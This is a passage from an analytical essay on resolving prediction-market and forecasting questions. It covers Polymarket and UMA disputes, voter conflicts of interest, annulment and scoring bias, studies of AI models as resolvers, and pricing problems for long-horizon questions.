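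On Polymarket's question about whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, someone proposed Yes and someone else disputed it. A later proposal of No was also disputed, so UMA's token holders decided the outcome. Particle.news' *Polymarket Confirms ‘No’ Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats* reports that they chose No, which became final on July 8, after more than $237 million in wagers. Losing traders pointed to the many news outlets that had called the outfit a suit, accused large token holders of manipulation and threatened legal action. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected the accusation. The earlier Yes proposal had also prompted claims of manipulation.

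Everyone agreed on what Zelensky had worn but not on whether it was a suit. Howard's clairvoyant could have described the outfit exactly and would still have had to ask what counts as a suit. One more sentence in the rules, such as "a jacket and trousers of the same fabric, with or without a tie", would have prevented most of the argument. The rules relied instead on a consensus of credible reporting, so the answer depended on words that journalists had chosen for other purposes.

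More evidence would not have helped the voters, and neither answer was clearly wrong. In such a case, the losers have to trust the procedure to accept the result. They had little reason to trust a vote by anonymous people, weighted by how many tokens each owned.

### Who won Venezuela's election?

The evidence itself was in dispute after Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024. The national electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it never published results by polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, showing about two thirds of the vote for its candidate, Edmundo González. Observers from the Carter Center, a US nonprofit, said the election could not be considered democratic.

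Polymarket's rules for its market on the winner of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election named official information from Venezuela as the primary source, but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting to suffice. The rules didn't cover a conflict between the two. UMA's voters chose González. People who had bet on Maduro objected that "primary" must mean the official result comes first, and Maduro did start a new term in January 2025.

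Their reading of the text was reasonable, even though the evidence favored González. "Win" can mean getting the most votes, being declared the winner or taking office, and in most elections the same person does all three. The tally sheets were strong evidence about the votes but irrelevant to who would govern. A question writer who wanted to know who would hold power should have asked who would be president on a certain date, and one who cared about the votes should have ranked the sources and planned for fraud.

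The case also shows an advantage of outside resolvers. Anonymous voters around the world had little to fear from the Venezuelan government if they rejected its official result. A resolver who always copied official results would have let one candidate's government decide how the market resolved.

### Judges who have placed bets

UMA lets token holders vote on markets in which they have a stake. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders argued over whether this was a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm lost when 87% of the vote supported counting it as one, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks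 Outrage*.

The Journal used public blockchain records to match UMA voters with Polymarket accounts. According to Chepkova's summary of the findings, at least 60% of active voters had direct links to a Polymarket account, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (the accounts that hold tokens) had more than half the voting power.

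Devor, in the financial weekly Barron's, found conflicts of interest far more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had resolved, 36 (72%) had voters with active bets. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two analyses. They probably differed in which disputes they included or how they linked voters to bets.

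In all 36 markets, those voters' votes matched their bets. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes will both buy Yes and vote Yes. Comparing them with equally well-informed voters who had no bets would give stronger evidence.

Polymarket told Barron's that the penalty gives voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, regardless of their other holdings. Lambur said the conflicted votes had not changed any results. Polymarket's argument is most convincing for outcomes that are easy to verify, and those seldom need a vote. Lambur may be right about the results, but the Trump–Xi market suggests that a large voter can move the price without determining the outcome, and someone who trades at the right moment can profit from that. Lambur had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets generally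 attract suspicion. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

A prominent voter known as Scout, who lost his place in a group called UMA.rocks over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on markets he had bet on. He told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". His argument has some merit, because people who follow an obscure dispute closely often do so because they have money on it. Courts face the same problem, so they have lawyers for each side inform a judge who has no stake. UMA's debate period similarly lets traders present evidence, but nobody can make an anonymous voter step aside, and a banned voter could easily return with a second wallet.

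### Later disputes and the US regulator

A dispute in June 2026 concerned the cut-off date for evidence. A Polymarket market asked whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. On June 1 the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Polymarket added a note that same day: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." UMA's voters upheld the "No" outcome. One trader quoted in The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* argued that the voters had no choice because they must follow the rules as Polymarket writes them.

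Setting a cut-off for evidence in advance is sensible, but adding one afterwards changed this question from whether the company sold bitcoin to whether anyone could prove by the deadline that it had. Polymarket's guide forbids clarifications that change a question's fundamental intent, and this clarification seems to have done that.

That same month, a market on an Iran peace deal, with $345 million in trades, stalled because the contract required a permanent peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In early December, UMA was reviewing a market on whether wallets belonging to Bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, would become active. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* explains that the rules cover wallets that a data company,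 Arkham, attributes to Satoshi, so the outcome depends partly on the company's labels. A lawsuit covered by Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, alleges that Polymarket's whole resolution process is open to manipulation. Polymarket may replace UMA's votes with a system based on its own token, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. Holders of the new token would still have a conflict of interest if they could bet on the markets they judge.

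US law requires exchanges regulated by the CFTC to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. According to the law firm ZwillGen, CFTC staff strongly encouraged exchanges in a March 2026 advisory to meet this requirement by settling contracts on authoritative league data or official government reports, rather than on a "consensus of yet-to-be-determined sources". That phrase roughly describes the formula Polymarket used for Zelensky's suit. The advice would work well for unemployment figures and football scores, but not for a case like Venezuela, where the official source was the problem.

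Exchanges can usually list a contract by certifying to the CFTC that it follows the rules, as Kalshi did with its student debt market. In a second advisory, on July 24, CFTC staff told exchanges to stop submitting templates that cover many possible contracts. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts* explains that some templates bundled contracts with different settlement sources or methods, which made it hard for staff to assess each contract. Neither advisory directly governs Polymarket's international platform, where UMA's votes take place.

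### When there is no clean answer

Sometimes even the best resolver can't find an answer that is both true and fair. Metaculus has two labels for such questions. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" if the state of the world is too unclear, for example because reports conflict or the expected data never appear. It uses "annulled", a label it introduced in April 2023, if the facts are clear but the question is not, perhaps because its criteria never covered what happened or because a statistical agency changed its methods. Neither kind of question counts toward forecasters' scores, but readers can tell from the label what went wrong.

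Prediction markets have to distribute the money even when an outcome is unclear. They can return everyone's stake, which means reversing every trade, including those of people who sold early at a profit. On Polymarket, if voters choose "unknown", Yes and No contracts each pay 50 cents. Kalshi settled its halftime-show market at the last traded price. A contract can also specify that anything short of a proven Yes counts as No, as in the Barron Trump market.

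Each rule changes what a sensible trader should pay for a Yes contract. In the table, a is the probability of a clear Yes, b of a clear No, and v of no clear answer. The last two columns give the break-even price for a likely event and an unlikely one.

| If there is no clean answer | Break-even price | a = 60%, b = 20%, v = 20% | a = 4%, b = 76%, v = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes returned | a / (a + b) | 75 cents | 5 cents |
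| Last traded price | a / (a + b), if that price is fair | 75 cents | 5 cents |
| Split 50/50 | a + v/2 | 70 cents | 14 cents |
| Resolves No | a | 60 cents | 4 cents |

With returned stakes, the price is the probability of Yes given that the market resolves properly. Leaving a question unscored has the same effect on Metaculus, where forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting a / (a + b). This forecast is misleading if the question cannot realistically resolve No. Suppose a question asks whether a government has a secret weapons program, and it resolves Yes if proof emerges but is annulled otherwise. Then b is zero, and every forecaster should report 100%, however unlikely the program is. Metaculus warns question writers about this imbalance.

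Splitting the payout pulls every price toward 50 cents. It also gives traders a reason to create confusion, since someone who bought an unlikely Yes at 5 cents gets back ten times that if the voters are persuaded that the outcome is unknowable. Settling at the last traded price rewards anyone who can push that price in the final minutes. Defaulting to No is simple and leaves little to argue about, but the price then measures the chance that someone will prove the event happened, which can be much lower than the chance that it happens.

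Someone who can void a question can profit by betting on it and voiding it if they would lose. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, any user can create a market and normally resolves it too, so Manifold limits creators' ability to void their own markets. Without limits, a creator could bet 100 units on Yes at even odds, collect 100 units if the answer was Yes, and void the market if it was No, for an expected gain of 50 units without any skill. Creators who haven't bet may also prefer voiding a market to defending an unpopular decision.

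### How annulment biases a track record

A forecaster's average score excludes annulled questions, which are rarely a random sample. If a forecaster answers 100 questions and the platform annuls 8, an average Brier score of 0.13 on the other 92 goes on the record as 0.13. Had the 8 resolved, the average over all 100 could have been anywhere from (92 × 0.13 + 8 × 0) / 100 ≈ 0.12, if the forecaster had been certain and right on all 8, to (92 × 0.13 + 8 × 1) / 100 ≈ 0.20, if certain and wrong on all 8. The gap between the best and worst case always equals the share of annulled questions, here 0.08.

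The platform can narrow the range because it has the forecasts, and few forecasters are certain about everything. If all 8 forecasts were 70%, each would have scored either 0.09 or 0.49, and the overall average would lie between about 0.127 and 0.159. That range is still about three times as wide as the good forecaster's 0.01 lead over the mediocre one in the earlier example.

Excluding annulled questions probably makes most forecasters look better than they are. Platforms often annul a question because something happened that its writer had not imagined, and confident forecasters may not have imagined it either. Annulment can also make forecasters look worse, for example when it removes a badly worded question with an obvious answer that almost everyone gave. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of the unfairness, since both lose the same 8 questions, but one of them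 might have been much better on those 8.

A platform could reduce the problem by publishing every annulled question, the reason it was annulled, and a best guess at the answer where there is one. Researchers could then recalculate the averages with those guesses included, without changing the official scores or payouts.

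## How reliable resolution is and whether its failure can be predicted

Most questions resolve without a dispute, and the fights over Zelensky's jacket and Venezuela's election are exceptions. How often resolution fails depends on what counts as failure. A question may turn out to have no usable answer, traders may dispute a correct answer, or a resolver may get the answer wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers have recently estimated how often each of these happens, mostly while testing whether AI systems could take over resolving questions.

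### When AI writes and resolves the questions

Bosse and colleagues started from 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. An AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent added precise criteria, which gave 14,073 questions. Further agents rated whether research and good judgment would help a forecaster, whether the wording was unambiguous, and whether an AI agent could later resolve the question. Keeping only questions with the top rating on every point and removing duplicates left about 11%. Outside experts rated a sample of 149. They accepted 75%, found 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

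Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro then resolved each question. They disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. The expert who resolved 100 questions by hand found four mistakes. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and two were questions the agents answered but should have annulled. In all, the expert would have annulled three of the 100.

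From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment and that the resolver errs on 4.9%. These estimates are slightly above the raw 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one failure and one success to the sample. For annulment, this gives (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%. The 95% intervals are wide because there were so few failures, running from 1.1% to 8.4% for annulment and from 1.6% to 9.8% for resolver error.

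Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so the AI pipeline is probably better than the human one on this narrow measure. If the AI pipeline's true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer such questions only about 4% of the time. But the AI-written questions all resolved within about three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for sources to disappear or for something to happen that the writer had not imagined.

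All three failures came from missing data rather than vague wording. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the data the question needed. The agents usually missed such problems. They annulled 5 of the 1,499 questions, although the expert's sample suggests that about 45 should have been annulled, and the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

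A 5% error rate makes it much harder to identify the better of two forecasters who are close in skill. In the earlier example, the forecasters say 70% and 60% about events with a true probability of 70%. If the resolver flips 5% of outcomes at random, the recorded outcome is Yes 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68% of the time. The better forecaster's expected lead shrinks from 0.010 to (0.60 − 0.68)² − (0.70 − 0.68)² = 0.006 per question, and detecting it takes about 1,500 questions instead of 520. Above an error rate of 12.5%, the worse forecaster has the better expected score, because the recorded frequency of Yes is then closer to 60% than to 70%.

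Real errors aren't random, so this is only a rough guide. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, stronger models still scored better, with Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. That would be unlikely if the resolutions were mostly noise.

### Showing that something did not happen

About 71% of the questions resolved No, so the resolver mostly had to establish that an event had not happened. A lack of reports is good evidence that a prominent event, such as a US attack on Greenland, did not happen, but it is not good evidence for obscure events, such as the sanctions listings in the earlier example or a tender for the East African extension of the Blue-Raman cable.

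Finding no evidence of an event is a stronger reason to resolve a question No when the search would probably have found the event if it had happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event had a 30% chance of happening and a search finds nothing. If the search would find such an event 99% of the time, a resolver who answers No has a 0.3 × 0.01 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7) ≈ 0.4% chance of being wrong. If it would find the event only 30% of the time, that chance is 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23%.

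The only record of an obscure event is often in a place that AI agents search badly. Bosse and colleagues found that nearly every agent they had used struggled with pages that require a form or a search box, content that loads only after a click, and figures deep inside long PDFs. Models also differed in how thoroughly they checked. One question asked whether the US transportation department would list any road-safety grants on its awards pages between mid-October and the end of 2025. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within that period, and answered. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognized that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

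### Voting, debate and shared mistakes

Kota tested whether several models together resolve questions better than one, using 1,189 questions from markets that Kalshi had already settled. Always answering No would have been right 59% of the time. The models were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota identifies as GPT-5 nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the results tables. Each model received the same set of up to ten search results and had to answer Yes or No, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

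A confidence-weighted vote among three models that answered separately was right on 83.4% of the questions. DeepSeek, the best single model, was right on 82.4%, so voting gained twelve questions. The gain was small because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 91%. The vote was wrong on about 17% of the questions, and if errors are random, a much lower rate is enough for a forecaster who says 60% to beat one who says 70%.

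Debate did worse, with an accuracy of 76.1%, lower than that of any single model. Kota had each model read the other two models' answers and arguments before giving a final answer, and attributes the result to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones to change their answers. But the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even if every bad change had flipped an outcome and no good change had, that would explain only 45 of the roughly 80 questions lost. The problem seems to have started before the debate. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the independent vote. A difference in the prompts might be responsible. The experiment gives little reason to expect debate to help, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

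Accuracy also varied by topic. The vote was right on 93% of sports questions, 91% of election questions and 79% of politics questions, but on 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of questions about companies. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, an earlier test by Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchain software, covered 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket outcomes. Kota reports that Chainlink's single-model resolver was right on 99.7% of sports questions but about 85% of cryptocurrency and politics questions.

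Kota's models had trouble with questions about prices, which are easy to look up in the right database, because the models had only articles from a general web search. One question asked whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 during a period that ended on January 1, 2026. All three models wrongly answered No because their ten sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and none confirmed that the index had passed that level. The models also wrongly answered No on whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because ten articles about the season's hosts did not mention him.

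Both mistakes come from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of a No, and Kota's models had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient. By contrast, Kota says the Optimistic Truth Bot, which UMA built to propose outcomes, can return "Too Early".

Agreement among the models was the best sign of a correct answer, and confidence helped predict correctness only when the models agreed. The table splits the questions at the median confidence, 0.91.

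| Independent answers | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415) |
| Two against one | 56.52% right (46) | 58.18% right (165) |

A platform could use the models' answers for the 563 questions on which they agreed confidently, 47% of the total, and send the other 626 to people. The models' answers would include 12 errors, and people could correct the other 191. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed, this would take about 136 hours. Sending people only the questions on which the models disagreed would take less time but miss 114 of the 203 errors, because all three models gave the same wrong answer. The models' 97.87% accuracy on the 563 questions may also be slightly too high, since Kota set the confidence cut-off on the same questions and the full set of 1,189 came from only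 703 markets.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would presumably misread fewer articles, but no model can find information that the articles don't contain, such as Glen Powell's name, which was missing from all ten articles.

### Agreeing with a ruling and being right

Wen and colleagues tested AI resolvers on harder cases: 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that had since resolved, drawn from the 140,582 in the platform's records in late October 2025. Five models answered each question three times, and each model's majority answer was compared with the final outcome. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the outcome in 89.58% of the markets, Alibaba's Qwen Max in 89.19%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%, GPT-4o in 78%, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search in 71%.

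That is impressive for disputed markets, though some of them may have been easy. Some probably never reached a vote, since Polymarket sends a market to UMA's token holders only after a second dispute, and Wen and colleagues describe a typical sequence with only one. If someone proposed an outcome before the event was over and someone else proposed the right one a week later, the market would count among the 259 even though nobody disagreed about the facts.

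The models may also have copied some of UMA's rulings from later news stories, although Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before each decision. The researchers also don't report how many of the markets ended in No, so it is hard to say how much better the models did than a resolver that always gave the more common answer.

More importantly, the test measures agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. A model that always agreed with UMA's voters would have repeated their wrong ruling on Ukraine's minerals deal. DeepSeek and UMA disagreed on 27 markets, and the study cannot show which was right. Kota's study has the same limitation because it treats Kalshi's settlements as correct. The expert check by Bosse and colleagues is better evidence of accuracy, though it covers only 100 questions.

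Outsiders can't easily audit past rulings. Nechepurenko (2026), in *From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome*, tested whether a researcher could reconstruct when the public evidence first became sufficient to settle a Kalshi contract. In a pilot on 25 past markets, he found the current rules for every market, but he couldn't recover the rules that had applied at the time or the official publication that settled the question for any of them. A search of 152,694 past contracts found none with adequate records.

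Kalshi may still have decided the contracts correctly. The evidence may have been clear at the time, but nobody can now match it reliably to the rules. In September 2026 Nechepurenko began archiving rules and official releases as they appeared, so that reviewers who have not seen Kalshi's decisions can judge the contracts.

### Predicting disputes from the rules

Four language models did little better than chance, or worse, at predicting which markets traders would dispute. Wen and colleagues gave the models twelve worked examples and then the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which had later been disputed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%. These results suggest that bad wording doesn't cause most disputes, since a careful reader could spot it on the day a market opened.

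Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets, and 63% of its warnings were correct. That implies about 186 correct warnings and 109 false ones, so it also flagged about 20% of the undisputed markets. On Polymarket itself, though, traders had disputed only 558 of the 140,582 markets, about 0.4%. Among 10,000 ordinary markets, Claude's warnings would look like this:

| | Markets | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
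| Traders dispute the outcome | 40 | 34% of 40 ≈ 14 |
| Nobody disputes it | 9,960 | 20% of 9,960 ≈ 1,992 |

Only 14 of about 2,006 warnings (0.7%) would be correct, compared with 0.4% if markets were flagged at random. For half of the warnings to be correct, with Claude still catching 34% of disputes, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.14%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of rules about whether Khamenei was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", a phrase that might arguably cover half an hour stuck in an elevator. Almost any rule contains a phrase as open to interpretation as that, and nobody knows in advance which one will matter.

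Wen and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong. GPT-4o scored 40% on 1,098 markets, which is much too low to be due to chance. Reversing its predictions would have given a score of 60%, higher than Claude's. The rules and dates therefore contained some information about disputes, but GPT-4o somehow interpreted it the wrong way round.

A newer and much larger study, *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), supports this. It examined 529,408 Polymarket markets with dispute records. Traders had disputed 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained a statistical model to predict disputes from features available when a market opened, including its topic, wording, planned duration and source. Given one disputed and one undisputed market, the model assigned the disputed one a higher risk 78% of the time. The 5% of markets it rated riskiest contained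 27.4% of the disputes.

This is a much better screen than Claude's, which is unsurprising because Claude saw only twelve examples. It would still raise mostly false alarms, because disputes are rare. Only 1.7% of the markets in the riskiest 5% ended in a dispute, so a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would work about ten hours for every dispute found. That might be worthwhile for the biggest markets, because disputed markets account for 5.8% of all trading volume in the sample.

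The type of source made a large difference:

| Source in the rules | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Market description only | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |

Mahrous and Di Pietro also compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, period and type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets whose rules had at least one clause about an edge case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with markets whose rules had none. Among markets with such clauses, more complete coverage was associated with fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that writers add these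 clauses when they expect trouble. If so, a model that treats the clauses as a sign that a dispute is unlikely will get its predictions backwards, as GPT-4o may have done.

These are correlations, so rewriting a market's rules in simpler language might not prevent a dispute. Some disputes have little to do with wording, and UMA's list of approved proposers might prevent some of those.

A low dispute rate doesn't guarantee correct outcomes either, because a manipulated contract could still count as a clean resolution. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines short contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Until early August 2026, Polymarket settled these on single snapshots of a feed that combines prices from many exchanges. A big enough price move on one exchange could push the combined price across the threshold that decided the contract. According to Mahrous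 and Di Pietro's summary, the manipulation affected five-minute contracts but not fifteen-minute ones.

Bosse and colleagues filtered their questions partly by wording, and few of the questions they kept were annulled. This doesn't show that the filter predicted failure, because they never resolved the roughly 12,500 drafts they discarded, which might have done almost as well. The low annulment rate is therefore compatible with Wen and colleagues' failure to predict disputes from wording. Resolving a random sample of the discarded drafts would test whether the filter predicted failure. Bosse and colleagues also filtered raw drafts, while Wen and colleagues gave their models rules that Polymarket had already published, so much of the worst wording was probably gone.

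The two studies also measured different failures, since traders can dispute a question that has a clear answer. Even annulment rates are hard to compare across platforms. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample, only 0.4% of Polymarket markets settled as anything other than Yes or No, while Metaculus annuls 8% of its questions. But over 40% of the markets in that sample asked whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes, and such questions give little reason for annulment.

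### Choosing an AI judge before trading starts

*How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, presents a proposal by the political economist Andrew Hall to give AI the final decision on how a market resolves. The market's creator would choose a specific version of a model, write the exact prompt and specify which sources the model can use. A blockchain would record these choices before trading opened, and traders who disliked them could stay away. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

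Such a judge has no bets of its own, and the platform can't add a clarification partway through a market, as Polymarket did in the Strategy market. Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that a judge has to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its quirks. But the market price would then partly reflect traders' forecasts of how the judge will rule, which is also a drawback of Metaculus's Resolution Council.

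An AI judge may not be predictable. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Graphics chips perform thousands of calculations at once, and small variations in the order they finish can change the output. A losing trader could rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict.

AI resolvers sometimes give different answers to the same question. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 of Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, about 5%. On Wen and colleagues' disputed markets, DeepSeek V3.1, the model that best matched UMA, gave differing answers across three runs in 12% of cases. The figure was 36% for GPT-4o and 4% for Qwen Max. Differences between web searches may have caused some of these changes in answers.

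Bankless reports that a company called EigenAI got identical outputs in 10,000 test runs by requiring the same model of chip and replacing the software that lets the order of calculations vary. This could settle disputes about what the judge answered, though not about whether the answer was right. The platform would also have to save the web pages the judge read, since a rerun on different pages could produce a different answer.

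Fixing the model in advance also gives attackers time to study it. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a company blog post, warns that models' mistakes tend to follow patterns. For example, a model may favor whichever side sounds more confident, or do worse in some languages. A trader who finds such a pattern could look for markets where the pattern will decide the outcome.

Attackers can tamper with the evidence instead of the judge. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris settled on the readings of a single airport sensor, which contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won over $21,000, and Gensyn reports that authorities were investigating whether someone had used a tool like a hairdryer on the sensor. An AI judge that relied on that sensor would have resolved the market the same way.

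Gensyn's own design lets an AI give the first answer and allows token holders to overturn it only by a large majority. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability ε and overturning its answer takes a share α of the votes. If the AI is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to impose a wrong outcome. If it is wrong, the attacker needs only slightly more than 1 − α to block the correction. Gensyn weights the ease of each attack by how often the opportunity arises and defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of two numbers:

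(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα.

Raising α lowers the first and increases the second, so the best threshold is α = 1 − ε, where the two are equal. With a 5% error rate, the threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 4.8%. If people with bets can influence the first answer, as in UMA's system, no threshold brings the worst case below 50%.

This argument's weakness is that it uses one error rate for every market. A 5% error rate is about right for Bosse and colleagues' carefully filtered questions, but Kota's vote was wrong on 42% of the questions that divided the models. An attacker would look for markets like those. With a 95% threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could protect a wrong answer. According to Gensyn, one holder had more than 25% of UMA's tokens in the minerals vote.

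Gensyn suggests lowering the threshold when the AI is less confident. That works only if the AI's confidence predicts whether it is right, which it hardly did on the questions that divided Kota's models. Their vote was right 57% of the time when average confidence was high and 58% when it was low.

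## Questions that take years or decades to resolve

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that resolved within a year, but people also want forecasts about 2050 or 2100. Resolution delay is the time between a forecast and the official determination of its outcome. A long delay causes four problems: there are few outcomes to learn from, traders' money sits idle, sources close and definitions change, and many forecasters will have changed jobs or died before anyone can score them. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

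### Few outcomes, and a skewed sample of them

Each question has only one outcome, which depends partly on chance, so telling the earlier 70% and 60% forecasters apart took about 520 questions. If they answered 50 ten-year questions every year, the first outcomes would arrive after ten years and the 520th after more than twenty.

Forecasting platforms have barely begun to collect outcomes for long-range questions. In March 2023, the average gap between publication and scheduled resolution on Metaculus was nearly 28 years, partly because some questions run for centuries. Only eight yes/no questions had scorable forecasts from five years before resolution.

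Early outcomes can also be a biased sample, because many questions, like the one about unemployment, can resolve early in only one direction. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within ten years, each event has a 30% chance, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the period. After five years, about 15 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. On those questions, a forecaster who correctly said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, and one who said 90% has a score of 0.01. After ten years, with 30 Yes and 70 No, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.57.

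Anyone who scores a long tournament partway through has to allow for questions that have not clearly resolved. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) checked a set of Metaculus forecasts on AI progress, with horizons from six months to over six years, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

### What a dollar in ten years is worth

At 5% interest, a dollar received in ten years is worth 1 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.61 dollars today, because 61 cents in a savings account would grow to a dollar by then. A trader who believes an event is 90% likely should pay no more than 0.90 × 0.61 ≈ 0.55 dollars for a Yes contract that would pay one dollar in ten years. Reading that price as a probability would give 55%, far below the trader's actual estimate of 90%.

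Buyers of No discount the payout too, so the delay creates a range of prices at which a trader won't buy either side, rather than simply pushing the price down. The same trader would buy No only below 0.10 × 0.61 ≈ 6 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price above 94 cents. Between 55 and 94 cents, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank. For someone who gives an event a 1% chance, that range runs from under 1 cent to 39 cents. A market could therefore show a 20% chance of something absurd for years without giving sensible people a reason to bet against it.

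Long delays can stop trading altogether, because a new pair of Yes and No contracts still costs its two buyers a dollar in total. If the Yes buyer believes the probability is q and the No buyer believes it is s, together they will pay at most 0.61 × (q + 1 − s). That reaches a dollar only if q exceeds s by at least about 0.63.

| Years until payout | Value today of 1 dollar | Most that a trader who believes 90% should pay | Disagreement needed for a new pair |
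|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 5 points |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 28 points |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 63 points |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.43 | Over 100 points, so no trade |

At 15 years, even two people who are certain of opposite outcomes couldn't agree on a price.

An exchange can fix most of this problem by investing the stakes and paying the interest to the winner. At 5% a year, the dollar held for each pair grows to 1.63 dollars in ten years. That payout is worth a full dollar today, so the trader who believes the probability is 90% can pay up to 90 cents.

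The closer the interest rate is to what traders could earn elsewhere, the better this works. A trader who could earn 8% would still pay no more than 0.90 × (1.05 / 1.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.68. One who also sees a 2% chance each year that the exchange will fail and lose the money would pay at most 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 times that.

Interest also doesn't make small pricing errors worth correcting in a long-running market. A trader who pays 85 cents for a contract worth 90 has an expected gain of about 6% on top of the interest, but over ten years that is less than 0.6% a year. If the market resolved next month, the trader could expect the same gain and soon reinvest the money.

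The play-money site Manifold has dealt with the problem by lending traders money against their bets. In a dispute over the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader said that loans made slow resolution only a small problem for them. Neither loans nor interest brings the outcome any sooner, and interest is no use on a site that awards only points.

### A question that outlived its tests

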